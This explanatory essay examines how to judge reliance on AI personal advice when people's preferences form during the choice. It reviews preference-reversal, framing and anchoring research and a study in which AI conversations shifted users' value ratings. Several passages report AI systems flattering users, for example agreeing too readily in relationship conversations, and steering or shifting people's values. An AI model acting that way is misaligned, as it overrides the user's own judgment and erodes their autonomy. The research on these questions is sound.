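# Judging reliance on AI advice by the user's own values when preferences are constructed

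## What does it mean to rely on advice that fits your own values?

Researchers who study human–AI decision-making look at cases where an AI system recommends something and a person makes the final decision. One of their main concerns is appropriate reliance, or when the person should follow the recommendation and when they should ignore it. If the question has a known answer, such as whether a scan shows a fracture, researchers can compare the advice with that answer. Personal decisions have no such answer, so a common proposal is to compare the advice with the person's own values. But people often work out what they want only while they are choosing, and the wording of the question can affect what they want. An AI adviser may therefore help form the preferences that people use to judge its advice.

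People often ask AI for personal advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked at a random sample of a million conversations with the company's AI system, Claude, and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6 percent of those, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these requests, 26 percent were about careers and 12 percent were about relationships.

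People also say they act on AI advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent of that group said they had followed the advice, and the rate was 64.8 percent among those who had discussed careers. These are self-reports, and 59.5 percent of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the model's advice. Some of the 75 percent may therefore reflect little more than a tendency to say yes.

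### A job offer in another city

A person is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner would rather stay where they both live now. The person describes the situation to an AI system and asks whether to accept. The system recommends accepting and gives its reasons.

The person's *preference* is their ranking of the options in this particular choice, such as accepting above declining. A *value* is a broader principle that they apply across many situations, such as security, achievement or care for the people close to them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, makes much the same distinction. Following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, it reserves "values" for guiding principles that hold across situations, and separates these from "shallow preferences" that operate only in specific instances.

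Knowing someone's values is not enough to tell you their preference. A person who cares most about their partner might decline the job to keep the household where it is, or accept it because the higher salary would pay for a life the couple could not otherwise afford. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which someone must choose between a promotion and more time with their children. One adviser can argue that caring for the family means being at home more, and another that it means earning more. Inferring values from a preference is no safer, since two people can prefer the promotion for different reasons. Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that AI developers tend to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, while philosophers increasingly doubt that preferences can be treated this way.

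*Elicitation* is any procedure for finding out what someone prefers. A friend could ask the person which option they would pick, what salary would make the move worthwhile, or how they would rate each city out of ten. The AI system is also eliciting preferences if it asks "which would you regret more?" before it answers.

*Reliance* is acting on the advice. The person relies on the AI system if they accept the job because the system recommended it. Trust is an attitude towards the adviser, and trust and reliance don't always occur together. Someone may have little faith in a chatbot and still do as it suggests because the employer wants an answer by morning.

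### Reliance when there is a right answer

On the usual definition, a person relies appropriately on an AI if they follow its advice when it is correct and reject it when it is incorrect. Following incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measure appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, the procedure had at least two steps, with participants answering alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice.

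The first answer matters because a final answer that matches the advice proves little. The participant may have thought the same all along. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. If the question has only two possible answers, that leaves four cases:

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Name of the case |
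|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Keeps their answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Keeps their answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Incorrect AI reliance |

Researchers turn these counts into two proportions. Relative AI reliance is how often people follow correct advice after starting with a wrong answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct initial answer after receiving wrong advice. Ideally, both equal 1.

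This way of counting has a weakness even where answers exist, because it grades each act of reliance by how things turned out. Someone who sides with an adviser that is right nine times in ten, and happens to meet the tenth case, has over-relied on this definition, although siding with the adviser was the sensible bet. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the quality of the bet from its result. Write *h* for the person's own prediction before they see any advice, *m* for the AI's recommendation, *a* for the answer the person finally gives and *y* for the truth. The person's level of reliance is then

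γ = Pr(*a* = *m* | *m* ≠ *h*),

the probability that they go with the AI, given that the AI disagrees with them.

Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the details of each case along with *h* and *m*, and who knows how the person's and the AI's predictions relate to the truth. Whenever the two predictions disagree, she picks the one with the higher expected score against *y*. The rate at which she picks the AI's prediction is the appropriate level of reliance, γʳ. A real person over-relies if their γ is above γʳ and under-relies if it is below.

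Suppose participants must predict whether each of 20 defendants will be re-arrested. A participant and the AI disagree about ten of them, and the rational decision-maker would side with the AI on seven of those ten. A participant who sides with the AI on nine over-relies on it. Another might side with it on seven, but not the same seven as the rational decision-maker. That participant relies on the AI the right amount, and their loss comes from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss.

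Neither definition works for the job offer. To use the table, someone would have to mark "accept" as correct or wrong. For the decision-theoretic definition, a researcher could still measure γ, since it is only how often people go along with an AI that disagrees with them. But γʳ depends on scoring *h* and *m* against *y*, and the job offer has no *y*.

The AI system may be wrong about rents in the new city, the tax on the new salary or the employer's finances, but the person can check these. They still have to decide whether the money and the career are worth their partner's unhappiness. Waiting to see how the decision turns out does not help much, because someone who moves never finds out how staying would have gone. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, describe such questions as having no universally agreed right answer, because the answer depends on changing circumstances,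 incomplete information and the user's own values. They conclude that the line between appropriate use and overreliance is harder to draw for these questions than for coding or fact-finding.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, reach a similar view of career and relationship advice. They suggest treating reliance on AI as appropriate if it leads to the outcome the person desired. This is sensible for many tasks, but the person with the job offer is still deciding whether to want a bigger career or a contented partner. A researcher who picks one of these as the measure of success makes that decision for them.

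Another difficulty is that Guo and colleagues assume the person makes their own prediction, *h*, before seeing the advice. Someone who consults an AI system because they have no idea whether to take the job may not have an *h*.

### The value-consistency standard

The proposal that this leaves standing is to let the person's values do the work of the missing answer. Let *A* be the set of options open to the person and *V* their values, including how much each matters to them relative to the others. The *value-consistency standard* is then:

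> Relying on advice to choose option *a* is appropriate if *a* ranks highest in *A* by *V*.

If some other option ranks higher by *V*, relying on the advice is inappropriate, however well the AI system argued for it.

*Who's in Charge?* contains the closest published counterpart to the value-consistency standard, a definition of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions are misaligned with their values. A conversation with an AI system is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person in any of these directions. The condition on actions is close to the value-consistency standard, but describes a failure to meet it. Park and colleagues applied the same idea. They used a questionnaire to score how important different values were to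 each of 121 participants, producing a *value profile*, and then presented dilemmas that each set two values against each other. The option that matches the higher-scoring value is the participant's "value-favored decision". One dilemma concerns a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics, and another concerns whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Park and colleagues used this rule to build advisers that agreed or disagreed with each participant, but did not use it to judge anyone's reliance.

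Expected utility theory is a standard philosophical account of how *V* ranks the options. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) lays it out as a procedure. For each option, the person lists the possible outcomes, judges how much each would be worth to them and how likely it is, multiplies worth by likelihood, and adds up the results. The rational choice is the option with the highest total, or any of those tied for highest. The ranking therefore depends on beliefs as well as values. A person who wrongly thinks the new employer is secure can pick the wrong city even if they are clear about what matters to them, which is a good reason for Sharma and colleagues to list accurate beliefs as a separate condition.

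A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the ranking depends on *V*. Suppose only two values bear on the job offer, achievement and closeness to the partner, and that the facts are settled. Accepting scores 8 out of 10 for achievement and 3 for closeness. Declining scores 4 and 9. If achievement carries a weight of *w* and closeness the remaining 1 − *w*, then

accepting = 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*,

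declining = 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*.

The two totals are equal at *w* = 0.6. For a person whose weight on achievement is 0.65, accepting scores higher, 6.25 to 5.75, so they may appropriately rely on the advice to accept. At 0.55 the totals swap, and relying on the same advice becomes inappropriate. When a decision is this close, a small change in *V*, or a small error in measuring it, changes whether relying on the advice is appropriate.

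People find the standard attractive because it leaves the question of how to live to the person whose life it is. Two people with identical offers can receive opposite recommendations and both do well to follow them, and no expert, company or majority has to decide which life is better. Sharma and colleagues defend a similar outlook. They hold that values are personal, that each person has to discover their own, and that an AI system that substitutes its value judgments for a user's risks disempowering that user, even if its developers mean well. The standard also allows someone to hand over a decision almost entirely, as long as the recommended option is the one their values favour.

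Judging advice by the user's own values also seems better than asking users whether they liked it. Among conversations that Claude's users rated, those that Sharma and colleagues flagged for moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Anthropic found that Claude agreed too readily with the user in 25 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with 9 percent of guidance conversations overall. A person who half wants to leave and describes their partner's reluctance unkindly could be pleased with advice that goes against their own values.

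The value-consistency standard has a gap because it tests only which option the advice leads to. *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* argues that, on normative questions without a right answer, the main failure is a model steering users towards a conclusion when it should help them form their own. An AI system could meet the value-consistency standard and still fail in this way if it pressed the person hard towards the option their values already favoured.

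### What the standard assumes about values

To use the standard, someone has to hold *V* fixed and compare the advice with it. That takes three assumptions.

1. **V exists before the advice.** The person must already care about achievement and closeness in some definite proportion when they open the conversation, even if they have never put it into words. Decision research casts doubt on this, because people often seem to form a preference in the course of choosing. Most of that evidence concerns preferences, and how far it extends to values is a separate question.

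2. **V does not depend on the advice.** If the AI system's case for accepting moves the person's weight on achievement from 0.55 to 0.65, the advice fits their values afterwards and did not fit them before. Experiments on conversations with AI systems give some reason to worry about this. Villiger describes the same problem in film recommendations, where a system can become more accurate by changing viewers' tastes to match its predictions.

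3. **Someone can measure V without changing it.** A researcher, or the AI system itself, has to find out the person's weights by asking. The evidence on elicitation is awkward here as well: people can rank the same options differently when they choose between them and when they put a price on each, so the answer may belong partly to the method of asking.

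## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

Standard economic theory assumes that people already rank the options before they are asked, and that a choice, a price or a rating merely reveals the ranking. In *Knowing What You Want*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a similar belief as an article of faith among students of choice. The belief implies that every method of eliciting preferences is neutral, but they had reasons to doubt it. If their doubts are right, the person with the job offer may not rank "accept" and "decline" until somebody asks, and the way of asking may affect the ranking.

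### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Much of the evidence comes from gambles, because researchers can set every feature of a gamble and know exactly what they have changed. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
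| P bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

A bet's expected value is its average result per play over many plays. For the P bet it is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, but the P bet nearly always wins and the $ bet has a prize four times as large.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Someone with a single ranking should put the higher price on the bet they chose. The students chose the P bet about half the time, and in 83 percent of those cases they put the higher price on the $ bet. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose a P bet. Students rarely chose the $ bet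 and priced the P bet higher, and 144 never did.

Indifference does not explain these contradictions. The students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Their ratings for the P bet averaged 3.10 when they later contradicted that choice and 3.06 when they did not.

A *preference reversal* of this kind breaks *procedure invariance*, the rule that a person's ranking should be the same whichever method elicits it. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, compares the rule to weighing two objects. The same object will be heavier whether you put them on opposite pans of a balance or weigh each separately on a sliding scale.

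To see why the reversal cannot come from a single ranking, write C(P) and C($) for the prices a person names, ≻ for "is better than" and ~ for "is exactly as good as". If each price captures what the bet is worth to them, then someone who reverses holds that

C(P) ~ P ≻ $ ~ C($) ≻ C(P).

The last step holds because C($) is more money than C(P). The chain starts and ends with the same sum of money, which implies that the person prefers that sum to itself. So either the person's preferences are circular, or prices and choices do not measure the same thing.

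Slovic reports that in 1990 he, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations by offering people a sum of cash between their two prices. For example, someone who prefers the P bet but prices it at $4 and the $ bet at $7 might be offered $5. If their preferences are circular, they will choose the $ bet over the $5 and the $5 over the P bet. If they overpriced the $ bet, they will choose the $5 over that bet, despite having priced it at $7. Only 10 percent of the reversals came from circular preferences. The other 90 percent were failures of procedure invariance, and overpricing the $ bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

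Lichtenstein and Slovic had already made the task more demanding in 1971. When 66 students named the most they would pay for a bet, rather than the least they would sell it for, reversals became less common but still followed about half of the choices of a P bet. In a third experiment, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings. They made every choice and named every price three times, and were reminded of their earlier answers before the last round. Six reversed at every opportunity, and five more sometimes did.

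Economists had good reason to hope the effect would go away. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, wrote that they designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible explanations, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid participants according to their decisions, let them say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks, tested for bargaining habits and ran the sessions themselves. The reversals persisted. Slovic describes further attempts with higher stakes, and one by Robert Reilly, who put the money on the desk in front of each participant and got somewhat fewer reversals but could not eliminate them. In a Las Vegas casino, with 25-cent chips, 87 percent of the people who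 chose the P bet in one typical pair asked more for the $ bet.

### Wording, arbitrary numbers and switched photographs

Describing the same options differently can also change which one people choose. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 percent chose to save the 200. Another group of 155 could let 400 people die for certain, or take a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of this group, 78 percent took the gamble. Both groups had the same options, so the difference in their choices is a *framing effect*. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with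 thousands of participants in 36 samples for the Many Labs project and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students a cordless keyboard, bottles of wine, chocolates and other products, and asked whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The students knew which of the two devices they preferred, but seemed not to know what a keyboard was worth to them.

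Starting amounts influenced people's prices even when they had already experienced what they were pricing. In another experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds. Some were then asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When asked for the lowest payment they would accept, the 50-cent group wanted 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group wanted 40. Both groups sensibly demanded more for longer noises, but their prices did not converge over nine rounds of practice. When Ariely and colleagues showed people several starting amounts in turn, the first had the most lasting influence.

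They call this combination of an arbitrary starting level and sensible responses to every later difference *coherent arbitrariness*. An observer who saw only the responses would think a stable preference produced them.

A preference, though, is a ranking, and rankings were more stable than prices. In one experiment, social security numbers affected the prices people put on the noise, but not where they ranked it in a list of annoyances such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Rankings were less stable when people had to trade one unpleasant experience against another. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade or hear the noise. The question specified one minute of noise for half of them and three minutes for the rest. Afterwards, the one-minute group would tolerate an average of 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and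 the three-minute group 162 seconds. The same three researchers went further in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, concluding that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

Replications of the pricing results have been mixed. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects of arbitrary numbers on the prices of ordinary goods, and none on the prices of lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller difference that was not statistically significant. A later meta-analysis by Maniadis and others found a moderate average effect. It seems safe to say that an irrelevant number can change the prices people give, but not that it usually triples them.

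Experiments on *choice blindness* test whether people notice when they get something other than what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the fifteen rounds used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed immediately in 13 percent of these rounds, and in no more than 26 percent counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other rounds, they explained why they preferred a face they had not picked, sometimes citing a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket, and shoppers noticed no more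 than a third of the switches.

Choice blindness shows that a fluent explanation of a choice is poor evidence of a prior preference. It does not show that people lack preferences, since they can easily lose track of a slight liking for one of two similar faces. In *Preference change through choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) open with a comedy sketch in which an inquisitor offers heretics "cake or death", and joke that this choice is one of the last places where economists can still safely assume stable preferences.

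### How a question can shape the answer

One explanation for preference reversals is that the format of the answer changes how much each attribute counts. Ignore the small losses in the two bets, and suppose that a person scores each bet by its chance of winning *p* and its prize *x*:

score = α log *p* + β log *x*,

where α is the weight on the chance and β the weight on the prize. The P bet's chance of winning is three times that of the $ bet, and the $ bet's prize is four times that of the P bet. The P bet therefore scores higher when α log 3 is greater than β log 4, which means when α/β is above about 1.26. Someone who gives the chance 1.5 times the weight of the prize while choosing will pick the P bet. If they weight the two equally while pricing, they will put the higher price on the $ bet.

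The weights could shift like this because a price and a prize are both in dollars. A person naming a price can start from the prize and adjust it downwards for the risk, and people tend to adjust too little. The P bet's $4 prize needs hardly any adjustment, but the $ bet's $16 prize needs a lot. One participant in the roulette experiment defended his price for a $ bet by saying that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was much lower than a half, he admitted that he had thought about the odds when he chose but not when he set the price.

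Slovic describes several tests of this explanation. If matching units cause preference reversals, prizes that are not money should produce fewer of them. In one study, reversals fell from 41 percent to 24 percent when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or dinner for two. Reversals also occur without risk. When participants were offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 percent chose the earlier payment, but 75 percent put a higher price on the later one.

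Choosing also biases people towards whichever attribute seems most important. Slovic's example is a pair of road-safety programmes, one of which saves more lives but at a higher cost per life saved. Asked to choose, 67 percent of people took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People can easily justify a choice by saying that it saves more lives, but to fill in a missing figure they have to decide how much money a life is worth. In another study, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer.

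The person with the job offer could face the same problem. Someone asked "What salary would make the move worthwhile?" has to answer in money, and so may focus on pay. If the question is "Would you go or stay?", the person may look for a reason they could defend to others, and loyalty to a partner is easy to defend. Neither question is obviously the right way to find out what the person really prefers.

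*Query theory* is another explanation, based on memory. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan (2007) set it out in *Aspects of Endowment* as a process with four steps.

1. A person who has to value something puts questions to their own memory, such as "why would I take this?" and "why would I leave it?".
2. They ask these questions one at a time, and the situation influences which comes first.
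3. Answering one question makes it harder to recall answers to the next.
4. They judge by whatever has come to mind, so the side they asked about first tends to have more in its favour.

Johnson and colleagues tested this on the familiar finding that people who own a coffee mug typically want at least twice as much money to give it up as non-owners would need to be offered to choose the cash over a mug. Owners tended to think first of reasons to keep the mug, and non-owners of reasons to take the money. When the experimenters changed the order in which people listed their reasons, the gap disappeared. They could also produce a similar gap among people who didn't own a mug. Researchers have used the same idea to explain why people tend to choose default options, a tendency also found in end-of-life choices.

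An AI system that begins with "what excites you about the new job?" might therefore get a different preference from one that begins with "what would you miss?". People also leave out objectives when nobody prompts them. When Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, the participants omitted nearly half of those they later recognised as their own. Someone deciding about the job could forget that they want to have children soon or live near an ageing parent, and remember as soon as someone mentions it.

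Preferences can also shift after the considerations have come to mind. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) had people choose between two job offers. As Simon et al. (2008) describe the procedure, participants first rated possible job attributes, such as different salaries, without any sign that these belonged together. When they rated the attributes again during and after the decision, their ratings rose for those of the offer they chose and fell for those of the offer they rejected. Adding a single feature that clearly favoured one job triggered this shift, but it also occurred without such a feature.

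This is a problem for anyone who measures what a person cares about once that person is already leaning towards accepting. The person may rate salary higher because of that leaning, and the advice to accept will then seem to fit their values. They may not notice the change. *Positive Illusions of Preference Consistency* (Wells and Iyengar, 2005) reports two year-long studies of graduating students looking for full-time work. The students believed that their preferences had stayed more consistent than their earlier answers showed. Those who most overestimated their consistency felt better during the search, were more satisfied with how it turned out and received more job offers, so they had little reason to correct the mistake.

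### The case for preferences that were there all along

Most of these experiments put people in an unfamiliar situation and asked for an answer within minutes. The economist Charles Plott argued that preferences should be hardest to see under these conditions. His *discovered preference hypothesis*, from *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people have consistent preferences but have to find out what they are. Their early choices are impulsive and short-sighted. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect what they want, and eventually they also take into account that other people are choosing sensibly. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but says that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

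Preference reversals fade under the conditions Plott had in mind. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared choices and valuations inside and outside markets, varying incentives, repetition and feedback. According to Slovic, this study and an earlier one by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu finally eliminated reversals, in markets that repeated the task, gave feedback and harshly punished inconsistency.

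But people can become consistent without discovering anything. If they were discovering an existing preference, they should reach the same price wherever they started. Ariely and colleagues tested something close to this by auctioning the unpleasant noise to small groups of students. Some groups had started from 10 cents and others from a dollar. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together around an arbitrary price, but the low and high groups did not converge. Students in the high groups earned 59 cents per noise on average, and those in the low groups 8 cents. Nine rounds is not long, and nobody in these auctions lost money by contradicting an earlier choice, so a defender of Plott could reasonably ask for a harsher test.

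Itamar Simonson, who had produced some of the best-known evidence for construction, later argued that researchers had taken the idea too far. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he proposed that people have *inherent preferences*, dispositions to like or dislike things they may not have encountered yet. For example, someone can be disposed to love a kind of music they have never heard, and no framing effect created that disposition. Laboratory tasks miss such preferences if they describe options with a few numbers and never let participants live with what they choose. Similarly, the person with the job offer may be disposed to be miserable in a large city, whatever they say beforehand. That preference would be real, but if it only becomes apparent after the move, nobody can use it to judge the advice before then.

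People's reactions to their own inconsistencies also count against a purely constructive view. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 participants in the roulette experiment who had reversed. The experimenter pointed out the inconsistency and, if that did not persuade them, explained how they could be turned into a "money pump". For example, someone might prefer the P bet but price it at $4 and the $ bet at $7. The experimenter sells them the $ bet for $7, swaps it for the P bet, which they prefer, and buys the P bet back for $4. They have lost $3 and own neither bet, so the cycle can be repeated. Six of the 11 changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

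People outside the laboratory can be keener to resolve inconsistencies in their preferences. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums where members of the West German public gave their views on energy policy, both intuitively and through a formal model that weighted their objectives. The two sets of answers often conflicted, and the participants were eager to reconcile them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, and later showed them where their own choices had broken those rules. Many revised their choices to fit the rules.

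Someone who revises a choice because they see it as a mistake must be judging it against something. It could be a preference they already had, or only a wish to be consistent. A person who chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher can become consistent by changing either answer, so the wish alone does not determine which one they change. In the roulette interviews, the experimenter also pushed harder the longer people resisted, so this pressure might have influenced the new answers.

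Another possibility is that people have preferences but can only read them imprecisely. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked a simple version of this. Suppose each person has a single true ranking, which puts the P bet first with probability *p*, and that people make random errors, at one rate when they choose and at another when they price. Let *a* be the share of cases in which they both choose the P bet and price it higher, *d* the same for the $ bet, *b* the share in which they choose the P bet but price the $ bet higher, and *c* the reverse. Working through the probabilities gives

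*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)].

In the first experiment *a* was 0.085, *b* 0.425, *c* 0.031 and *d* 0.459, so the right-hand side is just over 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) can never be more than 0.25. Random errors of this kind should also produce similar numbers of reversals in both directions if people are evenly split between the bets, but there were nearly fourteen times as many in one direction as in the other.

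In newer accounts, the noise depends on the task. A mistaken price for the P bet is unlikely to go far above $4, the most anyone can win, but a mistaken price for the $ bet can go as high as $16. Noise alone could therefore push prices up more for the $ bet. Collins and James (2015) conclude that the response format and noisy choice together explain preference reversals. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) asked people how sure they were of their valuations and found that those who were less sure gave answers closer to an intermediate default.

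The same evidence can sometimes support either view. In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2020) had people choose between gambles and sure amounts of money, and found that attitudes to risk changed with the spacing between the sure amounts. They conclude that people construct their risk preferences "on the fly". But someone with a real but imprecise preference might also switch near the middle of whatever list they saw. The disagreement matters to an adviser. If the person with the job offer has a real preference but reports it noisily, asking several times and averaging the answers should bring the adviser closer to what they want, but if they are constructing the preference, their answer may keep changing with how the question is asked.

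Broad values seem much steadier than the preferences in these experiments. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 4,000 adults in New Zealand for three years and found that people who cared more than others about a value, such as security or achievement, mostly still did at the end. Conversations with AI systems may change values faster, but this evidence suggests that few people come to a decision without any values to guide them. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue that people have attitudes rather than the preferences of economic theory. In their account, people are for or against things, more or less strongly, but have trouble expressing this in dollars.

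A person can care steadily about both achievement and their partner without having a settled rate at which they would trade one for the other. A questionnaire showing that someone cares about achievement more than most people do does not provide that rate.

### Where the job offer falls

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) take a middle position in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, arguing that people construct preferences when they are new to something and develop stable ones with experience. A first-time parent buying a pushchair does not know whether to want a heavy one for stability or a light one for handling, while a parent who has owned a heavy one may be certain. In their first experiment, 84 students were introduced to a set of unpleasant noises. Some read descriptions, some also heard the noises, some made easy choices between them, and some made hard choices with real trade-offs. Preferences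 stabilized fastest among those who made the hard choices. Later studies in the paper found that choosing, and choosing repeatedly, also made preferences more stable.

Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) gives a fuller list of conditions under which people are likely to have definite preferences to report. The job offer meets only some of them.

| People are more likely to have a settled preference when | The job offer |
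|---|---|
| they know the subject at first hand | They know their work and their partner, but perhaps not the new city |
| they have lived with the results of similar choices | Few people move for a job often enough to learn much from it |
| the decision matters enough to think about | It does, and they may have thought about it for weeks |
| the consequences are few and easy to compare | Pay, career, friends and a partner's happiness have no common unit |
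| they are deciding in a single role | They are deciding both as an employee and as a partner |

Slovic, too, puts jobs and careers among the important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices in which people construct their preferences. On balance, preferences about the job offer are probably largely constructed, though much less so than the price someone puts on avoiding an unpleasant noise. The person has years of experience of what makes them happy at work and at home, but they have rarely had to weigh one against the other. Hoeffler and Ariely's results suggest that this kind of practice makes preferences more stable.

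How much construction matters also depends on how close the decision is. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices for a product rather than one exact price, so an irrelevant number can change the decision only if the asking price falls inside that range. The same applies to the job offer, where, in the invented figures used earlier, accepting and declining tied when achievement had a weight of 0.6. Someone whose weight on achievement can vary from 0.1 to 0.3 will decline however the question is put. If the weight can vary from 0.5 to 0.7, the order of the questions could determine the choice, and people in that position probably have more reason to ask for advice.

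## Can talking to an AI system change the values a person brings to a decision?

A conversation with an AI system can change how people rate their own values, even if the system recommends nothing. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) provides the clearest evidence and includes the job offer among its test cases. People who talked through such dilemmas with an AI rated personal ambition higher afterward, though the change had almost disappeared by the next task. In other experiments, researchers told the AI to push people's values in a particular direction, and some of those changes seem to have lasted longer.

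### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Rahman and colleagues took 200 adults in the United States through three rounds. In each round, participants read a dilemma someone had posted on Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice to that person and completed a values questionnaire. One dilemma was the job offer. The other two involved an 18-year-old whose stepfather wanted him to study law instead of becoming a personal trainer, and a 23-year-old about to move away from a family that depended on him for money and care. All three set a person's ambitions against their ties to people close to them.

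Nobody used AI in the first and third rounds. In the second, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The researchers instructed each model to act as a "thinking partner" and help the participant reason, without arguing for any value, recommending an action or settling the question. Every conversation opened with the same prewritten question about what was worth weighing, which gave the model no opinion to agree with. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words. The researchers had produced it with the same three models, and it only restated considerations already in the dilemma.

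The questionnaire was one of Schwartz's, in which people read short descriptions of someone's aims and rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. Rahman and colleagues split its 57 descriptions into three sets, so that nobody saw the same one twice, and checked on another 100 people that the sets gave similar scores. They then sorted the answers into four groups of values:

| Group | Examples | Side |
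|---|---|---|
| Openness to Change (*O*) | independence, new experiences | Personal |
| Self-Enhancement (*E*) | achievement, power | Personal |
| Conservation (*C*) | security, tradition | Social |
| Self-Transcendence (*T*) | care for people close to you, concern for everyone | Social |

Their main measure was the difference between the two sides:

personal focus = (4*O* + 3*E*)/7 − (5*C* + 5*T*)/10.

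The multipliers are the numbers of descriptions in each group. A score of zero means someone rates the two sides equally, and a positive score means they lean towards the personal side. To estimate the effect of talking to a model, Rahman and colleagues subtracted the control group's change in personal focus since the first round from each AI group's change.

All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the conversations, the three AI groups were on the personal side. Personal focus rose 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. Dividing these differences by the spread of first-round scores gives effect sizes of *d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, shifts of these sizes move someone from the middle of the group to above roughly 64 to 69 percent of it.

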